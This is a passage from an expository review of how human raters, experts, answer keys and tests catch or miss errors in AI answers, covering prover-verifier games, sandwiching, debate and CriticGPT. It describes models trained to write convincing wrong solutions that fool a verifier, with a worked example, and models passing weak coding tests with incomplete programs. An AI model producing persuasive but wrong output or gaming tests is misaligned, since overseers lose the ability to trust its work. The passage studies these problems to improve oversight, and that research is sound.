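Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers combined these verdicts and classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

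They then showed a selection of answers to 96 members of the public, who didn't know who or what had written them. Each person judged ten answers, imagining they were the patient.

| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, high accuracy** | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| **AI, low accuracy** | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| **Doctor** | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

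Lay readers judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. They found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors', which may help explain these ratings. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

"Low accuracy" doesn't always mean wrong, so the 87% isn't strictly a false positive rate. An answer that received one "yes" and three "maybes" was also put in this class. The physicians knew that they were judging AI answers, and a follow-up experiment suggests that this affected their ratings. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers, and scored the AI's significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, but the result suggests that the original panel may have been too strict.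 If so, lay readers were right to accept some of the low-accuracy answers.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a smaller study of newer chatbots, found a similar pattern. Five physicians gave the chatbots clearly different ratings, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy. Ten laypeople rated all of the chatbots favourably and similarly. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. If that holds more widely, training on lay approval could push a model away from the answers physicians prefer.

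But laypeople are sometimes critical too. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to people with cancer. For questions about medical decisions, the panel rated 57% of the physicians' replies mostly or fully trustworthy, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. For general patient education, the difference in trust was not significant.

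More experienced raters don't always report more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians' and a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines, as judged by evaluators at three levels of experience. The beginner reported factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. All three nearly always preferred the physicians' answers, but they agreed much less on which answers contained errors.

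### Blind grading by working professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives experts far more time than most human evaluations do. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or designing a factory layout, which came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, people in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which.

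A comparison took more than an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a grader saw the task. The main results use nine comparisons per task for each model. That is 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of skilled work, per model. Few developers have the resources to repeat this each time they change a model.

The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. By December of the same year, a score of 70.9% had surpassed that figure (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*).

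These scores measure professional approval, not correctness, because graders also considered structure, style, formatting and relevance. Claude scored higher than GPT-5 overall. It did especially well on appearance, including slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to check its work, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

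The graders had good reason to care about formatting. Before the change, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which a paying client would also reject. But a developer who saw only the win rate couldn't tell whether the model had improved at legal work or at formatting.

Losses are just as hard to interpret. When other professionals reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged the model's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the losses and better than the human's in 23%.

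Two graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them declared a tie. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on different, much shorter tasks, so even an hour of expert attention doesn't guarantee agreement. Despite the blinding, graders may also have guessed which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

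### Why experts disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight criteria. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between their ratings still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replies that might encourage hallucinations or suicidal thoughts produced some of the largest disagreements, and replies about ADHD produced the smallest.

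The disagreement followed a pattern. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on making the chatbot's limits clear, including 96% of the replies that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

In interviews, C said that only replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional earned a high mark. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' overall priorities also differed. A looked first for possible harm, B for whether the user would go on to seek help, and C for whether the reply suited the user's culture and circumstances.

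Jafari and colleagues conclude that psychiatrists' ratings differ on principle, so better measurement can't remove the differences. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. A reward model trained on these averages would learn a standard that no clinician holds.

That conclusion may go too far for this criterion. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, even if their values lead them to disagree about whether it should. Asking the two questions separately would leave less to disagree about, much as Coyne recommends splitting "helpfulness" into parts. The paper also describes its harm scale in two opposite ways, so C's high scores could mean that C found the replies the most dangerous or the safest. With only three psychiatrists, the study can show that such disagreement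 occurs but not how common it is.

Agreement varies a good deal between medical tasks. The table gives the ICC for a single rater because averaging over several raters always raises it. The last row is converted from a five-rater average.

| Raters and material | ICC for a single rater |
|---|---|
| **Psychiatrists on mental-health replies** | 0.27 overall, 0.09 to 0.30 by criterion |
| **Clinicians on diabetes advice** | 0.27 overall, 0.09 for clinical accuracy |
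| **Experts on traditional Chinese medicine cases** | 0.37 for how to take a medicine, 0.76 for the Western diagnosis |

The diabetes figures come from *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), and those in the last row from *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026). Experts may agree more on a diagnosis because it depends less on taste. The ICC of 0.09 for clinical accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an ICC can also be low when the answers are all about equally good. If every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, even small differences between raters make up most of the variation.

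A simple percentage can also overstate how much experts agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged individual points from peer reviews of research papers. They agreed on whether a point was correct 86% of the time, and on how significant it was 60% of the time. But the correctness question had two possible answers and the significance question had three, and the scientists considered most points correct. The paper's Cohen's kappa for correctness, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is 0.28. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on correctness about 80% of the time.

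Experts may also be unable to state the standards they use. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They first adapted the model with information about each expert's background, then added the expert's own written criteria. Adding the criteria made the model match one expert better and seven worse, and made no difference for the ninth. Perhaps much of the experts' judgment was tacit. But they wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising their scores, and the technique for adapting the model may handle written rules badly.

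### Expertise, time and information

Most comparisons between experts and other raters change several things at once.

| Study | Who judged | What they could see | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toral and colleagues** | Professionals and non-experts | The same text | Native language |
| **Läubli, Sennrich and Volk** | Professionals only | Single sentences or whole articles | Different texts in each condition |
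| **Freitag and colleagues** | Professionals and crowdworkers | The same documents | Three ratings per passage or one |
| **Shekar and colleagues** | Physicians and laypeople | The same AI answers, but only the physicians knew the source | Different questions about each answer |
| **Patwardhan and colleagues** | Professionals only | The task and all its files | No non-experts for comparison |

The translation studies provide the best evidence that expertise and information each matter. Given the same documents, professionals noticed differences that crowdworkers missed. But professionals who saw only single sentences found no significant difference in how well the two versions conveyed the meaning. A developer who hires experts but doesn't show them the context may therefore gain very little.

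None of these studies varied time on its own. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, while the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes per answer. These studies don't show how well the professionals would have done in three minutes, or the readers in an hour. The effect of time probably depends on the kind of error. A careful non-expert with enough time could catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. But without reference works, extra time would do little to help the same person notice a wrong drug dose, which a pharmacist might see at once.

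### When experts also supply the training data

Experts are most useful as an independent check when their approval has not already shaped the model. If developers train on experts' ratings and then evaluate the model with similar experts, they are again using the same kind of rater for both, though a more capable one. Errors that these experts tend to miss will remain hidden.

The made-up case A from earlier can illustrate this if its raters are experts. Their probability of approving an answer is 0.8 if it is correct, 0.1 if it contains an error they usually catch, and 0.7 if it contains an error they usually miss. Laypeople approve correct answers just as often, but they can't tell the two kinds of error apart and approve either kind with probability 0.7. The reward and β are the same as before.

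| | Correct | Errors experts usually catch | Errors experts usually miss | Wrong answers that new experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 50% | 30% | 20% | 34% |
| **After training on lay approval** | 57% | 26% | 17% | 34% |
| **After training on expert approval** | 73% | 5% | 22% | 58% |

Training on expert feedback produces a much better model than training on lay approval. But new experts would approve 58% of the expert-trained model's wrong answers, compared with 34% of the lay-trained model's. As in the original case, the rate is higher because training has removed most of the errors that experts could catch.

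Experts from another field might catch some of the errors that remain. For instance, a statistician may notice a flaw in a medical answer that physicians overlook. This depends on the new judges having different blind spots, which a more senior panel from the same profession may not have.

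## What changes when answers are checked against ground truth?

Even experts approve some wrong answers, and they often disagree with each other. A correct answer key avoids both problems. In 2023, researchers used tests with answer keys to measure how often a group of highly rated chatbots answered correctly.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

After ChatGPT's release, many developers hoped to catch up with it cheaply by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. This training used no human ratings, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the small models were copying a style that raters had already approved.

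Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The researchers also tested the models on factual questions, programming problems and the MMLU knowledge test. Training on the posted conversations improved none of the models' scores and lowered some. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and the table gives the small models' scores for comparison.

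| Model | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| **13 billion parameters** | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the small model also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time with the most training data. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms in a tidy list that was completely inaccurate.

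Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss such errors. This is plausible, but they measured approval and correctness on different prompts, so the study gives no false positive rate. Some of the approval was probably deserved, because imitation made the models much better at following instructions. The researchers also removed coding prompts from the human test because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably.

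The drop on Natural Questions may be partly due to answer format. The test requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs could lose points even when its reply contains the right answer. The training examples that raised the score had answers only a few words long. Format is less likely to explain the lack of progress on MMLU, where a model only has to pick an option.

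### Does training on correct answers make them easier to check?

Developers could reward correct answers directly instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues did this, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or fell. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of training can make solutions harder for people to check.

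Researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and began to work through the same problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the correct number.

To measure legibility, the team had 75 contractors judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and the team collected 15,983 verdicts. The paper presents human accuracy only in charts, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They were also slower. Their accuracy fell most on problems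 that the model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

Part of this increase may come from how the study scored the contractors. They had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the answer key covered only the final number. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a muddled derivation that ended in the right number was therefore marked wrong. Such derivations probably became more common, because training rewarded only the final number.

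A model can be more useful even if its solutions are harder to check. Suppose one model solves 40% of problems, and raters correctly judge 90% of its right solutions and 90% of its wrong ones. A second model solves 80% of problems, but raters correctly judge only 80% of each kind. Of every 100 solutions from the first model, raters approve 36 correct ones and 6 wrong ones. From the second, they approve 64 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. The second model's approved solutions are therefore more reliable (94% correct, compared with 86%), but raters also reject 16 of its correct solutions, compared with 4 of the first model's.

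### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility by training two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute and estimates whether each solution is correct. It stands in for a human reader, who may also be less capable than the model being checked. The aim is for the pair to have two properties:

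- **Completeness:** the prover gives a correct solution to every problem, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

Soundness requires a verifier to reject even the most misleading solution a prover could produce, which is much stricter than requiring a low false positive rate on ordinary answers. Neither people nor neural networks can be expected to meet this requirement perfectly. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that was usually right, a verifier that usually accepted its correct solutions, and a low false positive rate under a limited set of attacks.

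Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. The prover learns two roles, which it receives through its prompt. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights. The sneaky prover now has to find a different way to fool the verifier.

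Each solution's reward depends on V′, which is its score minus the average score of a batch of solutions. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A helpful prover that writes a convincing but wrong solution therefore gets a lower reward the more convincing the solution is.

In one sneaky solution, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, but then gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. Every step after the division follows correctly from the wrong number, and a contractor without a calculator could easily miss the error.

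As training went on, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round, they judged these solutions as accurately as those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their verdicts.

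The method only works with a suitable verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard for people to follow.

The researchers also rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. They continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far with verifiers from later rounds, and with some it didn't within 8,000 training steps.

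Training for legibility limited the gain in accuracy. The helpful prover improved only half as much as a model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suspect it may be avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text.

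Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness, then a separate translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained with the earlier method. The training reward discourages convincing translations of wrong answers, but Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. It's therefore unclear whether people would find them easier to judge, or would notice the errors in the 43% that were wrong.

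A developer therefore has to measure correctness and legibility separately. Legibility, unlike correctness, depends on the reader's skill and time. Some solutions that readers couldn't follow in 45 seconds might have been clear in ten minutes.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these comparisons rely on the answer key being correct. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples of questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model apparently got wrong. They then corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions to create what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

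Some mistakes were obvious. One question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the listed answer was 2. For GSM8K, the standard set of grade-school maths problems, the paper gives the share of faulty questions as 5% in its text, but its table lists 27 in a sample of 300, or 9%. For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and labels caused more than half of the models' apparent failures.

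The remaining failures were real, but developers had tended to dismiss them as noise. For instance, when asked which of two events came second, several leading models of January 2025 named the first more than 85% of the time.

A few wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the listed answers are wrong, and a model's wrong answers never match them. Suppose also that raters approve 90% of truly correct answers and 30% of truly wrong ones.

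| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers that are truly correct** | 50% | 98% |
| **Answers that the key marks wrong** | 52.5% | 6.9% |
| **Share of those that are really correct** | 5% | 71% |
| **True false positive rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **Measured false positive rate** | 33% | 73% |

The bad labels hardly affect the result for the weaker model, but most of the stronger model's answers that are marked wrong are actually right, so raters who approve them appear to have been fooled. A researcher could easily conclude that the stronger model is far more misleading, even though the raters are exactly as good at recognising its errors as they were at recognising the weaker model's.

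*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty members and graduate researchers. Of the 308 apparent model errors they examined, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 came from faulty grading, and only 19 were genuine. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6·P/18.

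After the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, up from 47.3%. The two scores don't cover the same questions, because the auditors kept only 116 of the original 202. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, they repaired most of the faulty questions and kept 49 of 50. The model's score on that test rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

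*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert might solve a typical one in a day or less. By October, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model using web search and programming tools, had solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3 each. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

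The physicists could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite, hard-to-guess answer, and someone could redo the calculation to find the mistake. If the same experts had only rated the model's answers against their own solutions, they would have rejected correct work, and training on their ratings would have taught the model to repeat their errors.

But most of these checks started from answers marked wrong under the key, so they would mostly find errors that had lowered a model's score. If a model and the key share a mistake, the answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks it. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as a lower bound. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem on two of their six benchmarks by auditing questions whether or not the model had apparently failed them.

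### Tests that accept broken programs

For software, the answer key is usually a set of tests, which can be too strict or too lenient. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. Usually the tests were too strict. In one case, they required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned.

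OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete program can pass. Experienced engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

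The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some of those passes may be incomplete programs that the tests failed to catch, and others may be good solutions that happened to satisfy a badly specified test.

Memory can also help a model pass. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A remembered solution is still correct, but the score is then a poor measure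 of how the model would handle a new problem.

Weak tests do more damage when developers also use them for training, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. A larger test suite leaves fewer gaps, but a model can still earn a reward for a program that fails in a way the suite doesn't cover.

### What can a computer check in 2026?

Formal proof has the most reliable automatic check. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. A confident tone or neat layout doesn't affect the result. The open problems that Chandra and colleagues say AI agents have recently solved include the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems) and a well-known conjecture about percolation. Both solutions have formal proofs. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem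 they care about. They may also want an explanation they can follow, and the percolation proof has a separate written guide.

Other tasks have weaker checks or none at all.

| Task | Usual check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal proof** | A proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement may not match the intended theorem |
| **Calculation with one answer** | Comparison with a listed answer | The listed answer may be wrong, or a right number may follow from bad reasoning |
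| **Change to a program** | A set of tests | The tests may miss a defect or reject a valid solution |
| **Proof in ordinary prose** | Experts read it | They may miss a gap in the argument |
| **Legal memo, report or design** | Experts compare it with other work | Style and shared blind spots may affect their verdicts |
| **Choice of research question** | Experts discuss it | They may not agree on what makes a question good |

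Researchers can sometimes make a task easier to check by changing the question. Physicists often express answers as formulas, which can look different and still be equal. Chandra and colleagues therefore gave every quantity a specific value and asked for a number, so they didn't need a language model to decide whether two formulas matched. This makes grading more reliable but leaves the derivation unchecked. First Proof, a similar project in mathematics, relies on people to assess whole proofs.

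Much valuable work can't be reduced to a number. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to find a good question and turn it into a calculation before there is an answer to check. In their experience, AI agents asked to suggest new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, though they haven't measured this. OpenAI still uses trained reviewers for GDPval, despite the expense.

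Developers might hope that a model trained to be correct and legible on tasks with an answer key will remain so on tasks without one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training on a wide range of subjects could have this effect, but they trained and tested only on grade-school maths.

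## How can a study measure the errors its raters miss?

Raters can't report the errors they miss, so a study needs another way to find those errors. Researchers can choose a task where experts or an answer key can determine which answers are correct, but keep that information from the raters and out of the training. At the end, they use it to count how many wrong answers the raters approved.

### Sandwiching

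Researchers call this design sandwiching because the model knows more about the task than the people who supervise it and less than the people who score the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into an experimental method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

Suppose a language model was trained on a great deal of medical research, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. People without medical training try to make it give only sound medical advice. They can question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they are not allowed to ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Once they are satisfied, clinicians judge the model's advice.

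This approach is practice for questions on which nobody knows more than the model, done while experts can still catch the mistakes. For the current questions, the developers could have asked the clinicians in the first place.

Researchers can easily bring expert knowledge into such a study without noticing. Wen and colleagues, for instance, used the answer key to select their readers. Khan and colleagues avoided this by selecting judges for the quality of their written explanations and their agreement with each other, though judges can agree on a mistake.

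The design also assumes that the experts are right. On a moral question, the two groups may disagree without either being mistaken, in which case the gap between their verdicts is not an error rate.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which they replaced the experts with an answer key and did not train the model further. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions using a chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. One group answered questions from MMLU, the knowledge test, while the other answered questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 others without it.

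| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants alone** | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| **Assistant alone, best method** | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| **Participants with the assistant** | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| **Confidence-weighted vote of four assisted participants** | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| **Experts (earlier estimates)** | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the assistant did better than either the participants or the assistant alone. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask about each option in a new conversation, which exposed contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

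They also became more confident, and their confidence was little help in finding the remaining errors. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, it reached that level on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. About 16 of the 22 wrong MMLU answers and about 11 of the 14 wrong QuALITY answers therefore had the highest confidence. A developer who asked experts to check only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors.

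The results come from just four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task, one who had scored 84% on MMLU without help and another who had scored 89% on QuALITY. Sandwiching requires supervisors who know less than the model, but excluding these people may exaggerate how much the assistant helps. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to distrust the assistant. They seem to have learned little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half.

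### One adviser or two?

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges had to answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Unlike Bowman's assistant, which was meant to help, their human advisers sometimes argued for the wrong answer. Some judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half of the time. Others followed a debate between two advisers defending opposite answers. Most of the advisers belonged to New York University's debate team.

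Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two. When a single adviser defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues describe the single adviser as a worst-case version of RLHF, since a person who rates one model's answer also hears no opposing argument.

Later studies used language models as advisers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer model on little-known scientific and technological developments.

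| Study | Advisers | Accuracy without advice | With one adviser | With two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues** | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| **Michael and colleagues** | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| **Khan and colleagues** | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **Rahman and colleagues** | GPT-4o | 61% (one), 63% (two) | 60% | 70% |
| **Carro and colleagues** | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (one), 41% (two) | 49% | 58% |

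The COVID-19 study shows why a single adviser may not help. Judges held the false position in 39% of sessions before the adviser defended it and 63% afterwards. When the adviser defended the true position instead, support for it rose from 62% to 84%. (These figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues list separately for judges who started out right and those who started out wrong.) The adviser was about equally persuasive either way, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

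The newest result is weaker than it looks. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is unlikely to be chance, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges for the debates and 80 for the single adviser. With so few judges, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

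Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of these and other judges into group votes. After a debate, the group votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Debate may have worked better in the story experiments because judges could check some of what the debaters said. Both story studies marked quotations that matched the text, whereas the Claude debaters had no common source to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. Judges' confidence may also be a better guide to whether they are right when they can check the evidence. In Khan's static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. When Carro's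 judges were at least 85% confident, they were right only 75% of the time.

In all of these experiments, one of the two positions was correct. But a rater who compares two answers from a model may see two wrong ones, and then neither side in a debate between them would be defending a correct answer.

### Critiques and search results

A written critique from a single adviser can help raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out problems in Python code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review.

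CriticGPT still found far more of the bugs that other contractors had planted in the code than the contractors reviewing it did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

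McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that the rater pool had already missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

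A second reviewer from the same pool therefore found few problems. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Reviewers may also have accepted some critiques that described problems that didn't exist.

The form of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. More carefully collected human verdicts served as the answer key. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

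The AI fact-checker did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, getting 60.5% right compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found.

Showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. As they gained practice, even the search results stopped helping, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best division of work between people and AI keeps changing.

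None of these studies trained a model on the improved verdicts to see whether it then made fewer hidden errors. McAleese and colleagues say this experiment would be the ideal test but was too expensive. They also warn that a critic can introduce its own consistent biases, which training might amplify.

### A protocol for comparing a model before and after training

A developer or an outside researcher could test for hidden errors in six steps.

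1. Describe both rater pools, the one whose feedback trained the model and the one that evaluates it. The description should cover expertise, time, information, instructions and pay, as well as how much practice the raters have had.
2. Draw a random sample of questions and score both models' answers by a stronger standard, such as a checked answer key, a full test suite or experts with enough time. Nobody may use these scores to train the model, select raters or choose which version to release.
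3. Collect the raters' verdicts without telling them which model wrote an answer. The people who apply the stronger standard shouldn't know this either, and they shouldn't see the raters' verdicts.
4. Report the approval rate, correctness, rater error rate and false positive rate for both models, with margins of error.
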